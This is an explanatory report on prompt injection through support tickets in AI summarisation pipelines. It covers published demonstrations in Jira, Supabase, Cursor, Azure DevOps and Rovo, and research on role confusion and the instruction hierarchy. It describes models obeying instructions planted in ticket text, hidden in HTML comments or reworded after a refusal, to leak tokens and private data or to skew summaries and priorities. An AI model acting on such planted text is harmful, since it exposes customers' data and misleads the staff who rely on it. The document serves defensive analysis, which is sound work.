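# Prompt injection through ticket text in AI summarisation pipelines

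## How ticket text ends up in the model's prompt

A ticket is a support request, bug report or incident report, together with its comments and attachments. The person who writes it, the reporter, is usually outside the organisation that handles it. Many organisations now use a large language model (a program that generates text in response to text) to summarise each ticket in a few sentences, so that support staff don't have to read the whole thread. The model receives the ticket and the organisation's own instructions as one continuous text. A reporter can therefore include instructions for the model in the ticket, and the model may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

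Summaries save a modest amount of time. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared Airbnb sites where a model took notes throughout a case with sites that got one summary at the end. With continuous notes, handling time fell by 3% overall and by up to 9% in the most complex cases, which passed through three or more members of staff.

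### What the model receives

The prompt is all the text a model gets for one answer: instructions, the ticket, any documents the software has added, and earlier turns of the conversation. Software first splits this text into tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that means stop. Every model has a limit, called the context window, on how much text it can take into account at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory.

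That procedure does not itself separate instructions from the material to work on. Developers add some structure with role tags, special tokens that label a stretch of the prompt as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. In the scheme OpenAI (2025) documents for its gpt-oss models, each message opens with a special token and a header naming its role, and ends with another special token. The system message carries settings such as the current date. The developer message carries the application builder's standing instructions, which most people call the system prompt. User messages hold the input, assistant messages hold the model's output, and tool messages hold what other software returns. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to rank the roles in that order, with tools last. Developers who reach a model through an online service never see these tokens,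 because the provider's software writes them.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes everything the model receives, including its own earlier reasoning, as one continuous stream of tokens, divided by tags in the text into stretches with more or less authority. How closely models follow these divisions is an empirical question. OpenAI's list has no role for a ticket written by a stranger, so the builder has to choose one. The simplest summariser pastes the ticket into the user message, directly below the request to summarise it, which gives the reporter's words the same rank as the request. Delivering the ticket as tool output gives it the lowest rank on the list.

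### One ticket, from intake to action

A ticket arrives by web form, email, chat or telephone, and more messages are added as people work on it. In *Before the Ticket* (2026), Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella, who built a help-desk assistant for research computing at Purdue University, cite a university computing centre whose staff handled over 20,000 tickets from 2017 to 2023. Those tickets held almost 95,000 messages, or between four and five each. A summary usually draws on several parts of the record, so text from the reporter and text from staff end up side by side. ServiceNow, a vendor of service-desk software, builds its incident summaries from the short description, the full description, the state and priority, staff work notes and further comments, with resolution notes once someone has solved the problem.

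The Purdue team next cleaned its historical tickets by stripping HTML, issue-tracker markup and stray characters, normalising the spacing, and replacing email addresses and known names with placeholders. A language model then read each thread and extracted the question and its resolution, keeping commands, file paths, error messages and web addresses word for word. These steps were meant to protect privacy and make the text easier to read. An ordinary English sentence addressed to a model would pass through the cleaning unchanged, and the model doing the extraction would read it.

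Some summarisers use only the current ticket. *AI ticket summaries*, a help page from the software company Teamwork, describes one that includes internal notes by default. Others add retrieval, which means they search a store of past tickets or documents and put the best matches into the prompt. SolarWinds' *Ticket summaries* describes a service desk that searches closed tickets, approved solutions and knowledge-base articles before making suggestions, and keeps each search within a single customer's account. ServiceNow's *Exploring Now Assist for IT Service Management (ITSM)* describes an assistant that staff can ask for similar resolved incidents or for the caller's recent ones.

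The fullest public account of retrieval over tickets is *ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nokia Bell Labs about a system that writes fault reports for telecom equipment. For each new ticket, the system searches about 130,000 old ones by similarity of meaning and takes up to 80 candidates. A language model scores these in four batches of 20 and keeps five from each batch, then scores the remaining 20 again and keeps at most five, dropping any below a set threshold. The system adds the engineers' full investigation notes to the top two where such notes exist, and these can run to several hundred lines. A model may therefore read 80 old tickets before the system starts writing the report. Words from the old tickets' titles and descriptions also help determine which lines of the new ticket's log files the model sees. *ASTRA* is evidence of how ticket text spreads through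 a pipeline, but it provides little evidence of how exposed such a pipeline is to outsiders, because engineers wrote the descriptions in Nokia's collection.

A system can draw on old tickets through retrieval or through further training, and Barezi and colleagues tried both. Their retrieval version put the five closest problem-and-resolution pairs into the prompt. They also trained a small model further on 11,244 such pairs, so that it received only the question when answering. Two other models scored the answers to 400 held-out questions on a scale of one to five. The trained model scored higher than retrieval for correctness (3.20 against 2.86) but lower for completeness (2.85 against 3.11). Builders who want to keep strangers' tickets out of the prompt therefore have an alternative that performs respectably, but it moves that text into the training data, where a hostile author could still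 try to influence the model.

The software then assembles the prompt. At Airbnb, each prompt contains task instructions, case details, profiles of the customer and the staff member, the full history of chats, calls and emails, and the model's earlier notes on the case, with any staff corrections. ASTRA places its retrieved tickets in a labelled block and marks each as a high, good or possible match. In the same stream of text, it instructs the model to use the tickets only to cross-check what it finds in the logs.

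The model then generates its answer, which a second program may filter. Wu and colleagues use a small classifier that discards trivial notes and keeps those that record, for instance, a customer's problem or a solution that staff offered. The classifier checks notes for relevance but not for manipulation, so it may keep a false statement about the customer's problem.

Staff see a short summary. Zendesk, whose summary feature is on by default, limits summaries to 100 words. They cover the public comments and, if an administrator chooses, internal notes. ServiceNow's *Generating AI summary and next steps* (2026) describes an incident form that shows the issue, the actions so far and the resolution, followed by proposed next steps and up to four related records. Staff can copy the text into work notes or comments.

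When a staff member refreshes a Zendesk summary, the software saves it in a ticket field that can feed reports, ticket lists, business rules, reply templates and any outside program that reads tickets through Zendesk's programming interface. SolarWinds lists better answers from its own AI assistant among the benefits of good summaries, so a model's summary of one ticket can become input for the next. Some pipelines also use the model's output to make decisions. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) tests systems in which a model assigns each ticket to a queue and a later step decides whether to escalate it. A model may also be able to make tool calls, which are requests for other software to send an email, query a database or change a record. Ticket text can then lead to an action that nobody reviewed.

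### Where the idea of prompt injection came from

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had published examples in which a passage submitted for translation redirected the model to a different task. Willison later credited the Twitter user @himbodhisattva with coining the term earlier, in a 13 May 2022 question about "a prompt-injection attack".

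The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, which is possible when a careless programmer builds a database command by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor typed. A visitor who types a fragment of a command can then get it executed. Applications built on OpenAI's GPT-3 worked the same way, with developers joining their instructions to the user's text. Databases have a reliable fix, the parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models. One GPT-3 variant already had separate fields for instructions and input, but it was still vulnerable because separate fields for the programmer don't give the model separate channels. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that such a fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

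Those first cases were direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the person who submits the input. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, where the attacker plants text in material that the model will read while working for someone else, and the model follows that text as an instruction. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this against Bing's chat service and against applications they had built on GPT-4, and they listed wrong summaries of documents and emails among the possible results. They tested models from early 2023, so their demonstrations show that the attack can work but not how often it works now.

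An attacker can leave text where a search will find it, or send it straight to a system that processes incoming messages. Ticket text can reach the model both ways, because the summariser processes a ticket when it arrives, and a later search may retrieve it from the archive after it is closed.

Indirect injection is the form that matters for a ticket summariser, because a member of staff requests the summary but someone outside the staff wrote the text. A customer who tries to redirect a support chatbot attempts direct injection, but if that conversation then goes into a summary for staff, as Zendesk allows, the same words become an indirect injection. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list tickets with web pages, PDFs and emails as content that an outside attacker may control. They also distinguish prompt injection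 from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. A hostile ticket, one whose text is meant to steer the model that reads it, need not involve breaking those policies and might only contain a request for a lower priority.

This kind of text is untrusted because someone outside the organisation could have written or changed it, even if nobody has tampered with it.

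### A running example

A hypothetical software company summarises 60,000 tickets a month, six of which are hostile. Each prompt contains the company's instructions, the new ticket and ten tickets from the archive.

| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Share of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Company's instructions | 600 | 12% |
| New ticket | 400 | 8% |
| Ten retrieved tickets, 400 tokens each | 4,000 | 80% |
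| Total | 5,000 | 100% |

All of these figures are assumptions, chosen because they are easy to work with. The six hostile tickets are not an estimate, and a company that someone has decided to attack could receive far more. The other figures can be compared with published ones. Ten retrieved tickets is twice what ASTRA or the Purdue retrieval system passes on. At four characters per token, a 400-token ticket has about 1,600 characters. The median ticket in a public set of 28,587 that Maiorano uses has 426 characters, so the assumed ticket is long for a first message but leaves room for comments. The whole prompt, about 3,750 words, is small by current standards. The million-token window described in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* would hold 200 prompts of that size, so technical limits do not force the company to be sparing with old tickets.

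On these assumptions, 88% of every prompt is ticket text. Only one new ticket in 10,000 is hostile, but each summary draws on eleven tickets, and the software inserts old tickets into prompts 600,000 times a month.

### How to measure attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The rate depends on what counts as success. A test that counts only stolen data will give a lower rate than one that also counts a misleading sentence in a summary, even if the model behaves identically in both.

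Many pipelines also use a detector, a program or model that judges whether a text contains an injection. Its recall is the share of attacks it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is close to useless here because it can be high despite low recall when the thing to be caught is rare. In the invented company, a detector that never flags anything is right about 59,994 tickets out of 60,000, which gives it an accuracy of 99.99% and a recall of zero. Wu and colleagues found a milder gap in ordinary quality control when they checked an automated judge of summaries against an expert's audit. The judge's accuracy on whether a summary covered the customer's issue was 97.4%, and its recall was 59.3%.

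Because attacks are rare, false positives can also far outnumber them. Each percentage point of false positive rate adds about 600 wrongly flagged tickets a month, while the company receives at most six real attacks. Six attacks a month are too few to measure recall, even if someone identified them all, so recall has to be measured on attacks written for testing.

The measures combine into a rough forecast:

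successful attacks per month = hostile tickets × (1 − recall) × attack success rate

With six hostile tickets a month, a recall of 80% and an attack success rate of 25%, the expected number of successful attacks is 6 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.3 a month, or roughly one every three months. This leaves out any later prompts that include the same hostile ticket through retrieval. It also uses the same success rate for tickets the detector misses as for those it catches, though there is no particular reason the two rates should be equal.

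A more serious problem is that all these rates were measured on a particular collection of attacks. A defence that stops every attack in a fixed collection may do much worse against an adaptive attack, which someone develops with knowledge of the defence and revises until it works. Even repeated attempts without any learning help the attacker. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts. Reporters seldom see the summaries of their own tickets, which slows learning, but anyone who buys the same support software can test attacks on their own account first.

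## Listing who can write into the prompt and what a summary can set off

Before choosing defences, a builder needs to know who could have written each part of the prompt and what happens to each part of the output. The best starting point is a real prompt, copied exactly as the software sent it to the model, because the page that staff see can leave out text that the model receives. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports an example from Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects. Researchers put instructions in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display, inside the description of a proposed code change. The reviewer saw an ordinary description, but the AI agent also received the comment.

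The account that created a ticket also doesn't always show who wrote its text. Many companies automatically copy tickets from a help desk such as Zendesk into Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* points out that an outsider can then get text into Jira by emailing the support address. An inventory that lists only "Jira users" as able to write Jira tickets would miss that person.

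For the hypothetical company, the inventory of the prompt might look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Who can write it | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company's instructions | The company's developers | The template may insert fields from the ticket |
| Subject and body | Anyone who can email the support address | Text that the staff's screen doesn't show |
| Display name | The reporter | It may end up in the middle of the instructions |
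| Comments | The reporter, staff, anyone copied into the email thread | Staff paste in text from outside |
| Attachments | Whoever made the file | The reporter may have got it from someone else |
| Ten retrieved tickets | Up to ten earlier reporters, plus staff | Closing a ticket doesn't remove its text |

Display names get their own row because developers tend to treat them as labels. If the template tells the model to summarise a ticket "from" somebody and then inserts the name, a stranger has written part of the company's instructions. Staff comments need similar care, because a support agent who copies a customer's email into a work note puts the customer's words under a trusted name. The archive has by far the most possible authors. If the company keeps two years of tickets, the archive holds about 1.44 million tickets, and the search could put any of them into a prompt.

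Some assistants also accept typed requests from staff, and these belong on the list. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a flaw in Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, that let an attacker write the request and hide it in a link. An employee who clicked the link opened Rovo with the request already filled in, and Rovo ran it as the employee's own.

The other half of the inventory lists what the model's output can set off. Suppose the company also asks the model to give each ticket a priority, saves each summary in a ticket field, and posts summaries of urgent tickets in a staff chat channel.

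| Output | Who or what reads it | What it can set off |
|---|---|---|
| Summary on the ticket page | Support staff and their browsers | A reply, refund or escalation; the browser may load an image from an outside address |
| Suggested priority | The queueing software | A place in the queue, or a call to an engineer at night |
| Saved copy of the summary | Reports, business rules, later prompts | Whatever any rule does with that field |
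| Summary in the chat channel | Staff and the chat program | A request to any web address in the summary |

The chat row is there because many chat programs fetch the page behind a posted link to show a preview. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* describes tests by the security firm PromptArmor in which a planted instruction got a model to post a web address containing private data. The chat program fetched the address, which sent the data to the attacker's server before anyone clicked. Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio was vulnerable, as was Slack with certain bots.

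Business rules are harder to trace because the people who wrote them may work in another team and not know that a model now fills in the field. A builder should search for every rule and outside program that reads the field, and repeat the search when someone adds another rule or program.

### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a quick test for a finished inventory. A system is open to data theft if its model can read private data, also reads content that an attacker could have written, and has a way to send data out. The attacker can then plant an instruction telling the model to find private data and send it out. The attack needs all three capabilities, so removing any one prevents this theft.

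Exits are the hardest of the three to count. Willison includes any web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link a user might click, because a web address can contain data that whoever runs the site can read in the server's logs. Varonis adds webhooks (automatic messages from one program to another), logs and connections to outside services. It cites the SearchLeak attack, in which data escaped through trusted services and the browser's behaviour even though the assistant had no internet access.

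Willison lists 17 cases of this kind of data theft in commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That protects the data, but the model may still follow the planted instruction and write something false.

The hypothetical company fails Willison's test even though its model can't make tool calls. Every prompt includes a stranger's text. The private data comes from ten old tickets, most of them probably from other customers. Data can leave through images on the ticket page and previews in the chat channel. Blocking both would be a real improvement, but an attacker could still get data out if a member of staff clicked a link.

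Microsoft recommends a stricter version called the Agents Rule of Two, which allows a workflow at most two of the three capabilities. The rule's third capability covers changing anything as well as sending data out. That suits ticket work better, because a summariser that sets priorities changes the order in which staff deal with customers. Willison's test is about data theft, so it would not count that change.

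### What researchers have demonstrated

The published case closest to an ordinary ticket summariser came from the security company Cato Networks on 19 June 2025. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrates an attack on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help desk, where customers file tickets through a web portal. A month earlier, Atlassian had released a server for MCP, an open standard for connecting models to data and tools. An outsider filed a hostile ticket, and a support engineer later had Claude Sonnet process it. Acting with the engineer's permissions, the model collected internal data from the help desk and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. The outsider, described as anonymous in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*, never had access to the MCP server.

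Willison (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, could not tell whether Atlassian had responded with a fix. He doubted that Atlassian could fix much, because a single connector that reads public tickets, reads private data and posts public replies is insecure by design. He advised requiring a person's confirmation before the model posts anything an attacker might see. In an undated note to customers, Atlassian lists prompt injection among the risks of MCP and recommends minimal access, human approval before any change, and logging. The note also describes connecting an AI program to Atlassian products as the customer's choice, which leaves most of these precautions to the customer.

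A few weeks later, General Analysis described a similar theft through Supabase, a database service for app developers. Willison (2025) summarised it on 6 July in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects to the database through an account exempt from the rules that limit which rows each user may see. A hostile ticket could therefore make Cursor read a private table of access tokens and copy the contents into a new message on the ticket.

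Supabase disputed parts of this account. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that MCP does not bypass the database's row rules, but acknowledges that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. The two descriptions are compatible because a database can enforce its rules correctly and still exempt a powerful account. Supabase also says no customer has reported a leak through MCP. One of its engineers complained publicly that General Analysis had not followed the company's disclosure process or answered its messages.

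By then, the company had encouraged read-only access, wrapped query results in warnings against following instructions inside them, and tested whether weaker models resisted the attack. The engineer said that the published attacks stopped working. By September, Supabase was more cautious and wrote that such measures had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. Its main advice became never to connect AI agents directly to production data, the live data of real customers. Teams that summarise real tickets can't follow that advice, because those tickets are production data. Read-only access is easier to adopt. Supabase's documentation recommends it by default, but users have to turn it on. It would have stopped the agent from leaking data through the ticket, but an agent with another way to send data out could still leak it.

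Cursor did have another way to send data out, as Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs showed on 1 August 2025. Simakov connected Cursor to Jira and asked it for help with a hostile ticket. Cursor refused when the ticket asked openly for secret keys, but a reworded ticket got it to find an access token in the project's files. It could then send the token out in a web request or post it as a comment on the ticket. A second test used dummy cloud credentials stored outside the project. The agent read them even though Cursor's protection for such files was on. Cursor refused several tickets before one worked. Simakov had switched off automatic running as a precaution, so the agent stopped before sending the credentials.

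Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) explains why checking the Jira connector alone would not have found this problem. Jira supplied the untrusted text, but the tools for reading local files and making web requests were built into Cursor. Snyk's scanner had checked only connectors that users installed, until the company extended it to cover built-in tools. An inventory made by hand also has to cover everything the model can reach in one session.

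Zenity Labs reported the problem to Cursor on 27 June. Three days later the Cursor team called it a known issue, recommended connecting only to servers that access trusted content, and suggested a list of files for the agent to ignore. For a company whose tickets come from the public, following the first recommendation means not connecting the tickets at all.

In the Azure DevOps case, the attacker needed access to one project, and the agent had the reviewer's access to others. *Invisible Ink* (2026) credits Manifold Security with the discovery and gives 21 July 2026 as the publication date. After reading the hidden comment, the agent retrieved confidential wiki content from a project closed to the attacker and posted it on the attacker's code change. Underhill reports that Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the finding, which does not mean that it announced a fix. Microsoft's server already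 used spotlighting, a family of methods that mark or transform untrusted text to signal its source to the model. It applied spotlighting to wiki and pipeline content but not to descriptions of code changes. A table with a row for every field would have made that omission easy to spot.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August 2026, describes a user who uploads a file with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. The instructions make Rovo search Jira and the company's Confluence documents, add what it finds to the attacker's web address, and open that address. The attack worked even with web search switched off for the whole organisation, because that setting didn't disable the tool for opening web addresses. PromptArmor used a file in its demonstration but says that a support ticket could carry the instructions equally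 well.

PromptArmor told Atlassian on 23 May, received a case number two days later, and says it got no answer to its follow-ups in June and July. Atlassian was much faster to handle the flaw that Varonis found, in which a link supplied the request. According to The Hacker News (2026), Atlassian fixed it on its own servers on 8 July, and the flaw's reporter received a $6,000 bounty. As of 8 August, it was unclear whether the fix also affected the route through uploaded files.

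PromptArmor calls its attack "zero-click". The Hacker News objects that the victim still has to give Rovo the file and ask for something, and says it is accurate to claim only that nobody has to approve the step that sends the data. It also points out that both attacks reach only what the signed-in user can see. For a senior support engineer, that may be most of the company's customer records.

Rovo is on by default in Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, so a company may need to inventory an assistant that nobody there chose to install. Administrators can block it for individual apps, but on a site with several Jira products, Rovo's chat stays available as long as Rovo is enabled for any of them.

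Cato, Zenity, PromptArmor and Varonis showed that the attacks were possible on the products as configured, which is enough to justify closing an exit. They did not publish success rates, so a builder can't use the demonstrations to forecast how many attempts would succeed. Cato, PromptArmor and Varonis sell security products, which gives them a commercial reason to look for alarming cases but is no reason to doubt the findings, particularly where the affected product's vendor confirmed and fixed the flaw.

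### Attacks found in real use

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, anyone can file an issue, usually a bug report or feature request, against many public projects. Some projects run an AI agent automatically whenever an issue arrives. In 2026 Microsoft reported real-world prompt injection attempts in public projects that used such agents, across products from several vendors. In one attempt, the author hid the instructions in an HTML comment inside an issue, the same hiding place Manifold used in Azure DevOps.

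Another attempt got further, this time against a copy of a major open-source documentation project where an AI agent could search files, read them and propose changes. Someone filed an issue that looked like a feature request, and the agent added malicious code to a documentation page. If a maintainer or an automatic process had accepted the change, the code would have stolen login tokens from the page's visitors. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test attacks before trying them elsewhere.

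These issues were tickets from outsiders, and a model read them as part of its normal work, so the cases are directly relevant to a summariser. But the agent that changed the documentation had far more power than most summarisers need. Microsoft also doesn't say how many attempts there were, so its report gives no basis for revising the assumed six hostile tickets a month.

The attempts led Microsoft to test Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs an AI agent inside a project's automated workflows. In a test environment, Microsoft found that text from an issue or comment could make the agent reveal the secret key the workflow used to pay for the model. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released a fix on 5 May.

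Neither Rovo disclosure includes evidence of real attacks, and The Hacker News rightly adds that this does not prove that none occurred. Public projects are also much easier to observe because anyone can read their issues. A hostile ticket in a private help desk is visible only to the company that received it, which may never notice it or may prefer not to publish it.

### Harm from a summariser without tools

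Even if a company removes the model's tools and blocks every way it knows for data to leave the system, a malicious ticket can still change the summaries that staff rely on.

The simplest harm is a false or softened summary. For instance, a contractor that has to report its own mistake has a motive to make the summary sound milder than the facts in the report. Reporters could always lie in their tickets, but prompt injection can put the false statement in the company's own summary, where staff have less reason to doubt it. The reporter can also influence statements about things outside their knowledge or control, such as what a colleague supposedly checked last week. If the instruction is in text that the staff's screen doesn't show, even someone who opens the ticket will see a harmless report.

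A wrong priority can do damage before anyone has read the summary. Most reporters who want to manipulate the priority will want to raise it, and an impatient reporter can do this without criminal skill or intent. If the company marks 2% of its tickets as urgent, it handles about 40 urgent tickets a day, and one or two undeserved ones do little harm. A priority that is too low can do far more harm. For example, someone who has broken into a customer's account might add a comment to the customer's report of the break-in so that it waits in the queue over a weekend.

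Planted links are dangerous because opening one can install malware. Waizel and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which an intruder takes over a business partner's email account and files an ordinary-looking request. When a product manager uses AI to answer it, the model comments on every open Jira issue with a link to a fake internal page. An engineer opens the page, sees nothing interesting and closes it, but the visit installs malware. This attack requires a model that can write to other tickets. A model without tools can put the link only in its own output, but one click there could also install malware, and staff may trust the link more there than in a stranger's email.

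Staff often have the permissions that the builder removed from the model. They can issue refunds, reset passwords, change the email address on an account, and tell a customer what another department has decided. If a summary wrongly records that a colleague has already verified a customer's identity, the reader may skip the check and hand over the account. The company's logs would then show an authorised employee doing a routine task. Comparing the summary with the full ticket might reveal the error, but the company bought the summariser so that staff wouldn't have to read both.

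## Why the model can take ticket text for an instruction

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine handles commands differently from data. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers not to expect language models to do the same. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many people with web security experience misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it resembles SQL injection.

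A model performs the same next-token calculation on the company's instructions and on the ticket. It follows instructions because training has made a helpful response the likely continuation of a request. Nothing in the calculation checks who made the request. Detectors, spotlighting and special training are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

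David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. The Jira attack from Cato Networks fits this description, since the outsider couldn't read internal data but the engineer's AI assistant could. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. David C calls language models inherently confusable because he thinks they have no such fix, so builders can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. He adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

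Next-token prediction gives a model no built-in boundary between instructions and data, but the model might still learn one. If its training included enough examples of a model ignoring requests inside tool output, ignoring them would become the likely continuation. How well models have learned to do this is an empirical question.

### Role tags and writing style

Developers use role tags to teach models the difference between commands and information. Ye and colleagues describe how the tags came about. If a user asked an early model for the sum of one and one, it might have continued the text with another sum. Users got better answers by typing labels for the two speakers, and developers later replaced these labels with special tokens that users don't control. Developers then trained models to treat text with a user tag as commands and text with a tool-output tag as information.

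In normal use, a passage's tag almost always matches its style. Text tagged as the user's, for example, also sounds like a person asking for something, so ordinary conversations can't show which of the two the model relies on. To separate them, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text for each model they studied and put each passage under five tags: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and tool output. This produced 1,250 sequences per model, with only the tag varying between versions of the same passage.

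As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it recalculates at every layer. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on weighted sums of those numbers, to predict which tag a token had been under. They left out the tag tokens themselves, so the probe could learn only how a tag changes the model's representation of the words inside it. For each token, the probe gives a probability for every role. The probability for the user role is the token's "userness":

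userness = P(user | hidden state of the token)

The researchers accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which it had never seen in training. They then took 200 conversations containing messages from real users and measured those messages twice, once with the correct user tags and once with tool tags around the whole conversation.

| Model | Userness with user tags | Userness with tool tags | Probability of "tool" with tool tags |
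|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in the second column, whereas it would have fallen close to zero if the tags had determined how the models represented the text. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. Their test closely resembles a pipeline that delivers tickets as tool output, because a ticket is also a message from a person asking for help.

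One experiment tested whether role confusion predicts successful attacks by having an agent summarise a web page that contained a hidden request to send out a private file. The request was worded the same way in all 1,000 attempts, but the text around it varied and sometimes misrepresented who had written the request. The agent complied in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest userness and 70% in the group with the highest. In a separate experiment, planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning also succeeded far more often than ordinary attacks.

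The rise from 2% to 70% is strong evidence that userness is a useful warning sign, but weaker evidence that it causes the failures, because the surrounding text could have changed the probe's reading and the agent's behaviour separately. Userness still predicted success when the researchers controlled for the role claimed in the surrounding text. All 1,000 attempts used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a large commercial model would comply.

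Position matters as well as style. The same probes showed that the further text is from the start of the prompt, the less it registers as system text, and that inserting system tags later made no difference. Ye and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the earlier finding that system prompts lose priority as they get longer.

The probe measurements cover only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A linear probe can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so a low reading for "tool" doesn't prove that the model has lost the information in the tag.

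Later work gives some evidence that models keep more of this information than Ye and colleagues suggest. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) describes probes for telling instructions from data. Its hardest test reversed the link between role and formatting, so a probe relying on features such as quotation marks would fail. The probes still scored up to 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This counts against the claim that models have no internal boundary between the two. But changing the formatting disguises text less than imitating a person's writing style does, and a model may hold information about a source without using it when it answers.

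*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, with 1,000 conversations in each condition. Role probes flagged the tool output in every conversation with an injection and in none of the clean ones. The researchers also had the user quote a passage and ask the model whether the user had sent it. Both models answered wrongly for every basic injection. When the researchers added a prefix, Gemma attributed every passage correctly and Qwen got 75% right, but the probes still flagged all of them. A model can therefore give the right source when asked while its hidden states still resemble those for another role, so asking a summariser where a sentence came from could be a poor test of whether it confuses roles internally.

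Probe results also depend on how researchers build the probes. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tests similar probes on Qwen and Gemma models to detect injections. They scored between 0.63 and 0.82 on the same scale, and the paper calls the analysis exploratory.

### What models do when instructions conflict

A builder can't usually inspect the hidden states of a commercial model, but anyone can compare its answers. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a definition of separation that depends only on what a model produces. Their imaginary ideal model has one input for instructions and another for data. Take a task s, some data d and an unrelated request x, and run the model once with x in the data and once with x in the instructions. If the model keeps the two apart, the outputs should differ greatly, because it should carry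 out x only when x is among the instructions. The separation score is the average difference:

separation = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here g gives the model's distribution of possible outputs, D measures how different two distributions are, and E is the average over many examples. A model that simply joined its two inputs would score zero, because both runs would be identical.

Nobody can calculate this exactly because there are far too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore used requests with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear by accident. In one example, the model must judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the passage ends with a question about what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the passage. The practical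 score is based on the questions the model answers when they are in the instructions, and is the share of those it doesn't answer when they are in the data. If a model answers 80 questions in the instructions and 60 of the same questions in the data, it scores 20/80, or 25%.

Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 examples. More capable models often scored lower, perhaps because they can do the task and answer the stray question in the data at the same time. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, while GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. The test was harsh because it put the data in the user message, which models learn to obey, but the simplest ticket summariser does the same. When the prompt clearly marked the data and told GPT-4 not to follow instructions in it, its score rose to 95.3%. GPT-4 still answered hundreds of stray questions, and Zverev and colleagues caution that it may have had an advantage because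 it had helped to write the test examples.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether models respect the ranking of roles, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy. They gave six models from 2024 two incompatible demands about an answer's form, for instance at least ten sentences in the system message and fewer than five in the user message. When given only one demand, the models met it in 75% to 91% of cases. When the demands conflicted, they followed the system message in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, averaged over several ways of writing the prompt. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the models' habits, such as the preference all six had for lower-case text over capitals, often affected the answer more than the ranking did.

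Most of the models rarely mentioned that their instructions conflicted, with rates ranging from 0.1% for a small Qwen model to 20.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. For a summariser, this may matter as much as the low obedience, because staff who read a manipulated summary would usually see no sign of the conflict.

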